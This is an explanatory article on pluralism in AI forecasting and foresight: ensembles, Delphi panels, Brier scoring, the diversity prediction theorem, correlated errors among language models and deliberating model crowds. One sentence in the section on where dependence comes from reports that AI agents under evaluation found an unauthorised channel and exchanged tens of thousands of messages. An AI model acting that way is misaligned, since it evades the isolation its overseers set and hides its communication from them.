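# Pluralism in AI forecasting and foresight: model ensembles, adversarial roles, minority reports and the right to reject the question

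## What pluralism means in a forecast or a foresight exercise

Pluralism in AI forecasting means designing an exercise that includes different models, methods, judgements and framings, tests them, and keeps them visible in the result. The usual alternative is a single headline figure, such as one date from one model or the average answer of one group. Interest in pluralism comes from governments, companies and research funders wanting to know when AI systems will reach certain abilities and what will follow, while the people they ask give answers decades apart.

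Most long-range AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, collects some of these forecasts. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. In early 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, centred on about 2033, though for a less demanding definition. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Differences in definition explain only part of this spread, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

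### Forecasts, foresight exercises and what each method produces

A forecast is a stated probability, or range of values, for an event or quantity that someone can later check. A foresight exercise is an organised attempt to think through possible futures, with or without probabilities. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) reserves the term "prediction" for systems whose parts we understand well enough to estimate a likely outcome, and uses "foresight" for cases with several distinct outcomes, which includes discussing which ones people would want. In *Anticipating futures*, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) describe the purpose of foresight as being prepared for the future rather than knowing it.

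Forecasting and foresight overlap, because a foresight workshop may attach probabilities to its scenarios, but they fail in different ways. A forecaster fails if the stated probabilities don't match outcomes over many cases, while the failure in a foresight exercise is never discussing something that later happens and that the participants could have prepared for.

In a survey, organisers ask many people the same questions and get a distribution of answers. The answers show what people in a field believe, though they depend on who replies and how the organisers word the questions.

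Participants in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event occurs, so a share that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. Metaculus instead collects probabilities directly and publishes an aggregate. Both respond to news faster than an annual survey. Markets have trouble with distant questions, because a trader's money stays locked up until the question resolves, and in a market with little trading a few wealthy participants can move the price.

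The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, is a survey in rounds. A facilitator recruits experts, who answer separately and anonymously and give reasons for their estimates. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments, including those from people at the extremes. The experts can revise their estimates, and in many versions anyone who stays outside the middle range has to explain why. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the result is a final median and spread with the experts' reasons. Anonymity limits the influence of senior or talkative members, but the facilitator still cannot tell whether an expert who moves towards the median was persuaded by a good argument or just dislikes being the outlier.

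A scenario describes one way events could go, including the causes that lead from the present to the end state. Planners normally write several, and Townend and colleagues advise choosing them to cover the bounds of what is possible, including improbable cases. In a variant called backcasting, planners start from a desired outcome and work out what would have to happen first. In a simulation game, people take on roles and make decisions as an invented situation unfolds, and their mistakes have no real consequences. The game produces a record of their choices and the reasons for them. In AGI wargames held in 2024, for instance, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

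### Marking a forecast: the Brier score

The standard mark for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no events, the common form is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

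Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that some AI system will pass a particular exam by December. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if one does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if none does, and lower scores are better. Answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful score to beat. Squaring the error also rewards honesty. If she really believes 80 percent, her expected score from saying so is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50 percent.

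A single score proves little because it depends heavily on luck. The average over many questions separates better forecasters from worse ones, and the same data show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Both measures require a stated probability (p) and a known outcome (o). A scenario without probabilities therefore cannot be scored, nor can a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2047 until AGI arrives or 2047 has passed.

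### Four places where pluralism can enter

The most familiar form of pluralism is the use of several models. An organiser can use a trend in computing power, a survey and a model of how AI speeds up AI research, instead of picking one. Forecasters call such a set an ensemble, whether they combine the results or present them side by side. Climate modellers have long worked this way. Townend and colleagues note that the analyst may be unable to tell which model is more plausible.

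Multiple models still need outside critics, because each model may contain undiscovered mistakes. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models of AI timelines, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) explain in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that when one person denies what another has asserted, each expects reasons from the other, so the group ends up with more evidence to consider. They are writing about the development of AI systems, but the mechanism is not specific to it.

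Disagreement can also last through a whole exercise and then disappear when the results are reported. Fazelpour and Fleisher observe that a majority vote eliminates a minority opinion, while an average keeps it but dilutes it. In a 2025 expert survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30 percent. A reader who saw only the median would not know how widely the panel had split.

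The frame is what an exercise takes for granted: its question, definitions, time span, list of outcomes and choice of participants. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that representing diverse people and values in AI systems is not enough, because the systems also fix what counts as an entity, a harm or valid evidence. A forecasting panel can have the same problem. Experts who agree to say when AGI will arrive have accepted that AGI is one thing and that it will arrive. Some AI researchers reject this, pointing out that a system may write code like an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning, in which case there may be no single threshold to date.

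### What pluralism is not

Adding participants does not by itself add models, critics or frames. Demographic variety is more likely to add them, but Fazelpour and Fleisher conclude that social diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of disagreement that improves an inquiry. It does make such disagreement more likely, because people in socially homogeneous groups tend to assume that the others think as they do, and they hold back dissent and fail to share what only they know. An organiser who wants disagreement about AI progress still has to check that the participants disagree about it.

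Pluralism also does not require equal time for all views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) treats climate scepticism as a hard case for pluralists, an example of dissent that may damage knowledge instead of improving it. The philosopher Helen Longino proposed four conditions for useful criticism: places to voice it, a real response to it, publicly recognised standards for judging it, and equal authority among the communities that take part. The condition about standards matters most here, because a dissenter who gets a hearing must then pass the same tests as everyone else. Some philosophers object that Longino's conditions still admit too much, including anti-egalitarian voices, so the standards may not settle every question about whom to invite.

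Pluralism in forecasting differs from relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* roughly defines as the view that truth and standards of reasoning are products of differing frameworks and have no authority outside them. Some relativists conclude that both sides of a stubborn dispute could be right, each from its own point of view. But two contradictory forecasts of a well-defined event cannot both be right. If one person says that the event will occur before 2035 and another says that it will not, one of them is wrong, and a pluralist keeps both answers only because nobody yet knows which. Philosophers of science call this "competitive" pluralism, in which rival explanations coexist until the community can identify the right one.

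Disagreement about the frame can last longer. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, as Sarma and colleagues note, because they are forecasting different things. Both forecasts can stay in the result permanently, much as a road map and a geological map can both describe the same valley. Keeping both is not relativism, because events will still prove each forecast right or wrong on its own terms. The border between pluralism and relativism is less clear in philosophy generally, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "contested and muddy" because many relativists also accept standards of judgement within a context.

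### Two hard cases

If fifty forecasters have all read the same three reports and little else, their panel may hold nearer to three opinions than fifty, because their errors are likely to move together. It may hold fewer than three if the reports draw on the same data. The panel's organiser can check by asking whether all fifty answers would shift in the same direction if one of the reports turned out to be wrong. This is a current concern in AI forecasting. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record behind such forecasts, lists "provenance concentration" among the obstacles to forecasting from that record, meaning that too much of the evidence comes from too few sources.

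The panel may still disagree, since people can draw opposite conclusions from the same report. So it can be plural in judgement while remaining narrow in evidence and frame. The organiser should not present the panel's agreement as fifty confirmations. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that agreement gives stronger support when people reach it by different lines of reasoning or from different evidence.

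A panel of three people who share no premise has the opposite problem. One might regard intelligence as a single general capacity that can be scaled up, another might regard it as a collection of separate abilities, and the third might think the whole question should be about institutions. The panel has ample variety in models and frames, but its members can't begin to test one another's claims because they share no standard for judging them, so they can only produce three separate accounts.

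*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) suggests that the first two members could state their assumptions openly, which would at least show them whether they disagree about facts or about philosophy. All three would meet the definition of pluralism once they agreed on an observation that would count for or against one of them, even if they kept their frames and still disagreed on the answer. If they can't find one, the honest result is three separate statements with no combined number.

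### Three aims that can conflict

People want pluralism for three reasons. The first is accuracy, because combining models that err in different directions can cancel some of the error. The second is to have plans that still work when something unexpected happens. Sarma and colleagues ask planners to prepare for a range of AI futures, including improbable ones with grave consequences, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies whose likelihood they still dispute. The third is legitimacy, since people affected by a decision can claim a say in the picture of the future behind it.

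Writers on public participation have long distinguished between such reasons. *“Opening Up” and “Closing Down”* (2008), a study of how societies appraise new technology, separates normative grounds for participation (roughly, that it is right in itself) from instrumental grounds (that it helps to secure an end such as public trust) and substantive grounds (that it leads to better choices).

A single design can serve one of these aims and harm another. In an invented panel of ten, nine members give an event a 5 percent chance and one gives it 60 percent because she has noticed a route to it that the others missed. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 10.5 percent. If events of this sort happen one time in twenty, the median has the better expected Brier score, 0.0475 against 0.0505, so an organiser who cares about accuracy will publish the median. A planner who reads only that number will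 not learn about the route the tenth member saw, which may have been the panel's most useful finding.

Legitimacy can also conflict with accuracy. An organiser who admits only superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, may get more accurate forecasts but exclude nearly everyone who will live with the consequences. Such conflicts are not inevitable. Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that public engagement can make social choices about biotechnology more rigorous as well as more democratic. Whether it does so for AI forecasts depends on how the exercise is designed, and nobody can judge the result until the organiser says which aim comes first.

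### The argument from unresolved forecasts

The main argument for pluralism in long-range AI forecasting runs as follows.

1. The long-range forecasts have not resolved.
2. Success on short-range questions does not show that a method works on long-range ones.
3. So nobody can choose a method for the long range by its record.
4. Relying on one method alone requires some ground for preferring it, and no other ground is strong enough.
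5. So relying on one method alone is unjustified.

The first premise mostly holds. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, treat AGI as a one-time event that has not occurred, so there is no outcome to score forecasts against. Some older predictions have passed their dates, but they offer little evidence of a reliable method. An analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions found that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures. Even when a forecast has resolved, it may be hard to credit the result to skill, because forecasts can bring about what they predict. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep.

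The second premise is only that nobody has shown that the skill transfers; some of it may. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. Sarma and colleagues take this as a sign that short-range skill may not carry over, but it is equally consistent with one of the two groups being right. Nobody can yet say which, so the third line still follows.

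The fourth premise is the most open to criticism. A track record is only one reason to prefer a method, and we know that some methods are worse than others. In one limited dataset, forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. Developers compare AI systems on standard tests called benchmarks, but once the leading models cluster near the top of a test, a trend line through its scores is no longer informative. Sarma and colleagues themselves rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and predictions of specific years as weak ones. Including many perspectives also creates problems. Fazelpour and Fleisher acknowledge friction between perspectives and barriers to communication across disciplines, and a minister who receives six incompatible forecasts may pick the one she likes.

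A pluralist can accept nearly all of this. Dropping a method with a known fault is part of testing, and usually more than one method remains. The ratings of signals narrow the options less than they seem to, because Sarma and colleagues say the ratings measure each signal's consistency and independence, not its accuracy about particular dates. Computing power may be a dependable signal and still leave open when AGI will arrive, because it is necessary but not sufficient for new abilities.

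The objection that using several methods takes too much time and effort is harder to answer in general. It is stronger if the shortest timelines are right, since much of the slow work to improve forecasting would then finish too late to be useful. A sensible limit is to add a method only if its result could change the decision. If a survey and a trend model both support the same precaution, a planner in a hurry can stop there. If they support different actions, leaving one out saves time but hides the disagreement from the person who has to decide.

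The argument for pluralism shows that no single method deserves exclusive trust, but it does not show that several together deserve more. If all the methods share a mistake, adding more of them will increase confidence in the mistake without correcting it. The argument also depends on the current state of the evidence, and the case for keeping a poorly performing method will weaken as forecasts resolve and track records grow.

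## Why independence matters more than numbers

Fifty forecasters who have all read the same three reports are equivalent to fewer than fifty independent ones, and the more correlated their errors are, the lower that equivalent number is. The same mathematics applies to people, statistical models and language models.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose that n people forecast a quantity whose true value turns out to be y. Write xᵢ for the forecast of person i and m for the mean of all the forecasts. The diversity prediction theorem is the identity

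(m − y)² = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − y)² − (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasters minus the variance of their forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on neural networks.

To prove it, split each person's error into two parts:

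xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)². Averaging over all n people removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. So the average squared error equals the spread plus (m − y)², and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 40, 60 and 80 percent, and the event happens (y = 1). Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. Their mean forecast of 60 percent has a squared error of 0.16, and the difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts. The squared error of a group's mean forecast is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The best member can still have a smaller error than the group, as the third forecaster does here.

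Making a crowd more varied doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because a change in the spread normally changes the average error too. If the first forecaster says 0 percent instead of 40, the spread more than quadruples, to 0.116, but the average squared error rises from 0.187 to 0.400, and the crowd's own error rises from 0.16 to 0.284. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that critics have made this objection, and he cites forecasting data from Reia and Fontanari in which a wider spread went with larger collective errors. The theorem is true of every crowd, good or bad, so an organiser can't use it to choose forecasters.

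### How many forecasters a panel is worth

Correlation between errors is a better guide. Suppose that n forecasters have errors that average zero, with the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation r. Then the variance of the mean forecast's error is

Var = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

This follows from adding up the errors. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the formula reduces to σ²/n. Comparing the two cases gives the effective number of forecasters, which is the number of independent forecasters whose mean would be equally precise:

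effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Twenty forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent forecasters. Three forecasters with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 3/1.2, or 2.5. If the individuals are equally accurate, the panel of three is better.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
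| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

As the number of forecasters (n) grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.5, a panel of any size counts for no more than two independent forecasters. The same arithmetic applies to models of AI progress that take their growth rates from one dataset.

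The formula makes panels with a common bias look better than they are. If every member overestimates by ten points, the mean overestimates by ten points however many members there are. The correlation doesn't reflect the shared bias, because it measures only how errors vary around their own average.

Forecasters also differ in accuracy, and independence can make up for some inaccuracy. Suppose Ann's errors have a variance of 1. Bob is just as accurate, but his errors have a correlation of 0.9 with hers. Carol is less accurate, with a variance of 1.5, but her errors are independent of Ann's. Averaging Ann with Bob gives an error variance of 0.95, barely better than Ann alone. Averaging her with Carol gives 0.625. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds that a weaker language model with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger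 but redundant one.

### Does diversity beat ability?

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) makes a stronger claim about teams that search for solutions. It relies on a 2004 result by Hong and Page. In the paper's restatement, a cognitively diverse group facing a sufficiently difficult problem can be expected to outperform a group of experts. The members work in turn rather than averaging their answers. When one gets stuck, someone with a different method takes over.

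An invented example shows how this can happen. A team wants to improve a machine, and the four possible designs are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. An expert can turn either of the two worst designs into the 3-point one but can't improve on that. A novice can't improve the two worst designs but can turn the 3-point design into the 4-point one. Starting from a design picked at random, the expert reaches 3.25 points on average and the novice 2.75. Two experts who know the same things still average only 3.25 when they work together, while an expert and a novice together always reach 4.

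The mathematical objection is that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, because it assumes that somebody in the diverse group can always make progress where the others are stuck. In the example, the two experts were in effect copies of each other, so the second could add nothing, while the novice knew exactly the step that the expert lacked. If the novice instead knew only how to turn the 1-point design into the 2-point one, he would still average 2.75 alone but would contribute nothing to the expert's work.

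Such assumptions may sometimes be true. Experts who trained together may well get stuck at the same point in a problem, and then a competent outsider adds more than a second expert. This is a good reason to look for people with different methods, but it doesn't support a general rule that diversity beats ability, because the outsider must still know something relevant.

The result also applies only partly to forecasting. In the example, everyone can see that a 4-point design is better than a 3-point one, but people can't compare forecasts of AGI in 2030 and 2045 this way. The Hong-Page argument therefore supports using mixed teams to find overlooked risks or routes to an outcome, where members can recognise a good idea once they hear it, more than it supports averaging a mixed panel's probabilities.

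Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that diverse groups are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Their example is peptic ulcers. Researchers disputed for decades whether excess acid or bacteria caused them, until an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria and most of the field gave up on the idea. A few dissenters continued, and by 1984 there was strong evidence that they were right. The case illustrates how a single early result can mislead many researchers at once, although such cases are easy to pick with hindsight, and communities also spend effort on minority hypotheses that turn out to be false.

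### What happens when forecasters talk

Experiments on human crowds have produced conflicting results on whether people should see one another's estimates. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues among those suggesting that social influence leads to herding and reduces accuracy, and several others in which interaction improved collective estimates.

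Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. In one experiment from *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds and saw the others' answers between rounds. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, but the crowd's average estimate may not have improved. By the diversity prediction theorem, if everyone moves towards the mean and the mean stays the same, the average individual squared error falls by exactly as much as the variance of the estimates, and the crowd's error does not change.

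Social influence can create misleading agreement. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes crowds whose initial estimates are biased. After people learn what the others think, their answers cluster more tightly around the biased value, so they seem to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

The remaining disagreement has much to do with who influences whom. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total and found that the effect of influence depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the initial estimates are distributed.

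Suppose five people estimate 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. After listening to the person who said 120, the other four each move halfway towards that number, which raises the mean from 100 to 110. If the true value is 100, the conversation has increased the error of the mean from 0 to 10. If the true value is 120, it has reduced the error from 20 to 10. Two experiments could therefore use this procedure and report opposite conclusions.

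An organiser can split people into small groups, so that members can correct one another but a persuasive person can mislead only their own group. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues cite several human experiments in which each group agreed on an estimate, and the average of those estimates beat the average of a large crowd of separate individuals.

### Crowds of language models

Language models allow a sharper test of these ideas because an experimenter can replace a mixed group of forecasters with three exact copies of one member while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with people.

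The first well-known study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), looked encouraging. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues asked twelve models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They queried each model three times per question and took the median of all the answers. The crowd of models had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters and 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The difference between the two crowds was not statistically significant, but 31 questions are too few to detect anything but a fairly large difference.

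The result is weaker evidence for crowds than it first appears. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to. Several of the twelve models were also closely related, including GPT-4 with and without web search, two versions of Google's PaLM 2, and both Llama-2-70B and a variant of it. The models also had a common bias towards "yes". Their mean forecast was 57 percent, while 14 of the 31 events (45 percent) happened, and taking a median cannot remove a bias that most of the models share.

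### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was about 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

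Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. But it would be hard to explain every result this way. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

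Both older and recent models tend to make the same errors as one another. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and sometimes every model chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of them, but the vote had no way to identify which model was right.

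Those results come from exam questions, and forecasts could be different. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome, had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula above. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

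Some of the 0.77 correlation between Spiro's models must come from events that surprise every forecaster, not from shared bias. If two people forecast the tosses of a fair coin and both say 50 percent every time, their errors will be perfectly correlated, though neither person is biased or has copied the other. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models reason alike. But a second model whose errors closely match the first's still adds little, just as a second forecaster who says 50 percent about a coin adds nothing.

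### Does mixing models improve forecasts?

Douven collected forecasts from fifteen models on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He based his main comparison on 94 questions that resolved after all fifteen models had finished training, so that the outcomes could not be in their training data. The models had no web access. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50 percent, and the median scored 0.343.

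He then trained a logistic regression on older questions to learn how much weight to give each language model, which lowered the score to 0.241. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. A model whose errors differ from those of the other models can be informative if there are enough past results to learn the pattern.

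This is interesting evidence that independence matters, but it is poor evidence that crowds of models forecast well. Even the best weighting only just beat a constant forecast of 50 percent. Its improvement over the plain average came from a minority of questions, and fifteen models are too few to estimate a correlation of 0.48 with much confidence.

Aitchison and colleagues studied stronger forecasters, with access to retrieved evidence, on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They scored all 101 ways to divide five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

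Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest model to replace. The best combination without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that the remaining models could make up for the loss of either. These differences are small. Aitchison and colleagues, of the company Mantic Technologies, picked the best mix on the same questions they used to score it and calculated no confidence intervals, so the ranking needs to be tested on new questions.

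The models in both studies answered separately, whereas Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had models discuss their answers. Their study used three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone and gave a short reason. Groups of three then exchanged brief messages for up to ten rounds while trying to agree.

In one study the models estimated how many disks were in a jar from photographs. In another they judged 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. In both, mixed groups of three discussed the problem and agreed on answers that were more accurate than the average of the same models' first answers. Discussion brought no significant gain when all three members were copies of the same model, whichever model was used.

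Another test covered the 2026 football World Cup, with forecasts of the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches. The models had no access to news, and their training had ended before the draw. In 31 of the 44 events, averaging the conclusions of the discussion groups gave a more accurate forecast than averaging the separate answers. The accuracy of the group averages was statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. This is far from showing that the models were as good as the market, because there were only 44 events and the favourite won 35 of them.

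Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had found a similar pattern with larger models. They put 202 Metaculus questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model forecast alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasons and forecast again. When the members of a mixed group had the same background information, their log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, fell about 4 percent, from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of the same model got slightly worse, though not significantly. The mixed groups' gain was one of four comparisons, and its p-value of 0.017 was not corrected for that, so on its own it would be modest evidence. The agreement with Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues makes it more convincing.

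Mixing models still reduces accuracy if one model is clearly the best. In three of the four studies by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, the best single model beat the mixed discussion groups. The best model was Google's for the jars and the football, but Anthropic's for the papers, where Google's did worse than the mixed group. Someone who knows which model is best for a question should probably use it alone. When no track record shows which model is best, as with long-range AI forecasts, a mixed group protects against choosing the wrong one.

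### Where the dependence comes from

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from competing companies make similar errors. They learn from much of the same internet text, their developers adjust them with similar kinds of human feedback, and they have similar architectures. His data could not separate these causes.

On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two models built on the same base architecture about 8 points more often, with other characteristics held constant. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A panel made up of the strongest model from each company may therefore be less independent than its mix of companies suggests.

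Dependence can also arise during the exercise. Agents that search the web may find the same article, and agents that can communicate may copy an early mistake. An organiser can't assume that agents are isolated just because they are meant to be. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026. They were supposed to work separately, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

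Human panels could become dependent in a similar way if their members all consult the same few models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but after allowing for their movement towards the correct answer, he found no significant sign of influence from the models. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so the question remains open. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than these models were, and may have had little reason to copy them.

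### How to protect independence

The simplest way to protect independence is to record every forecast before anyone sees another. Törnberg recommends this for AI agents that review research, and it works for people too. The members can still talk afterwards, and the organiser can use the first answers to check whether the discussion changed minds for good reasons.

Törnberg also recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is a starting point, since models from different families can still fail together. The organiser should therefore measure how correlated the models' errors are on questions that resolved after their training ended. Low correlation on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones, but the measurement will at least identify near-duplicate models.

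For the same reason, Törnberg wants a record of which model produced each answer. The organiser of a forecasting exercise could usefully also log the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and any answers it had already read. If a source later proves unreliable, the organiser can then find every forecast that relied on it.

Another option is to give each forecaster different evidence. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, this avoids herding among agents and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same material. But each forecaster starts with less information, so the approach depends on how well they share it later. Schneider and Schramm tried such a split but could not tell whether pooling the extra information helped, because it had no measurable effect on accuracy even when a model had all of it.

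### Can one model play many forecasters?

It is easy to tell one model to answer as an economist, then an engineer, then a trade unionist, and call the results a panel. These personas may add variety without adding independence, because an instruction changes what the model attends to but leaves its training data and most of its blind spots the same.

Personas may be useful for collecting ideas. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used simulated participants in a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people ask what would follow from a development, then what would follow from that. They applied it to four uses of AI, including a toy and a "griefbot". Thirty runs for each use produced 86 to 110 consequences, which they filtered and merged into 27 to 47 distinct risks. Human participants, some of whom had AI assistance, named 13 to 33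 risks per use. Experts' risks were typically less far-reaching than the simulated participants', but other experts judged them more likely.

That is evidence of breadth, but it doesn't show that the simulated participants make independent errors, which Fröhling and colleagues did not set out to test. They recommend leaving the judgement of the risks to people. Exchanging answers brought no gain in the experiments with copies of one model, which is discouraging, but those copies did not have contrasting personas.

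A simple experiment could test how independent personas are. A researcher would give twenty personas to one model and collect their forecasts on a few hundred questions. The correlation between their errors could then be compared with the correlation between repeated runs without personas, and between different model families. If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the twenty would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters. Until someone reports a much lower correlation, an organiser should count a panel of personas as one forecaster when judging how much its agreement proves.

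## Ensembles of models of AI progress

Two people who accept the same facts about AI can give very different dates for AGI because they use different models of what drives progress. One may expect AGI once developers can afford about as much computation as needed to train a human brain. The other may extend a trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Doubt about which model is right is called structural uncertainty, while doubt about a number within one model is called parameter uncertainty.

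Many current forecasts start from a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. Sarma and colleagues give a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested in December 2025. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take about 8.6 more doublings. That would happen around the end of 2030 if the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, or in late 2028 if it doubles every four months, as some forecasters now estimate.

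Whether AI systems' time horizon on METR's tasks doubles every four months or every seven is a matter of parameter uncertainty. There is also structural uncertainty about whether the doubling time will stay constant, and about whether a system with a one-year horizon on those tasks could do a year of real work.

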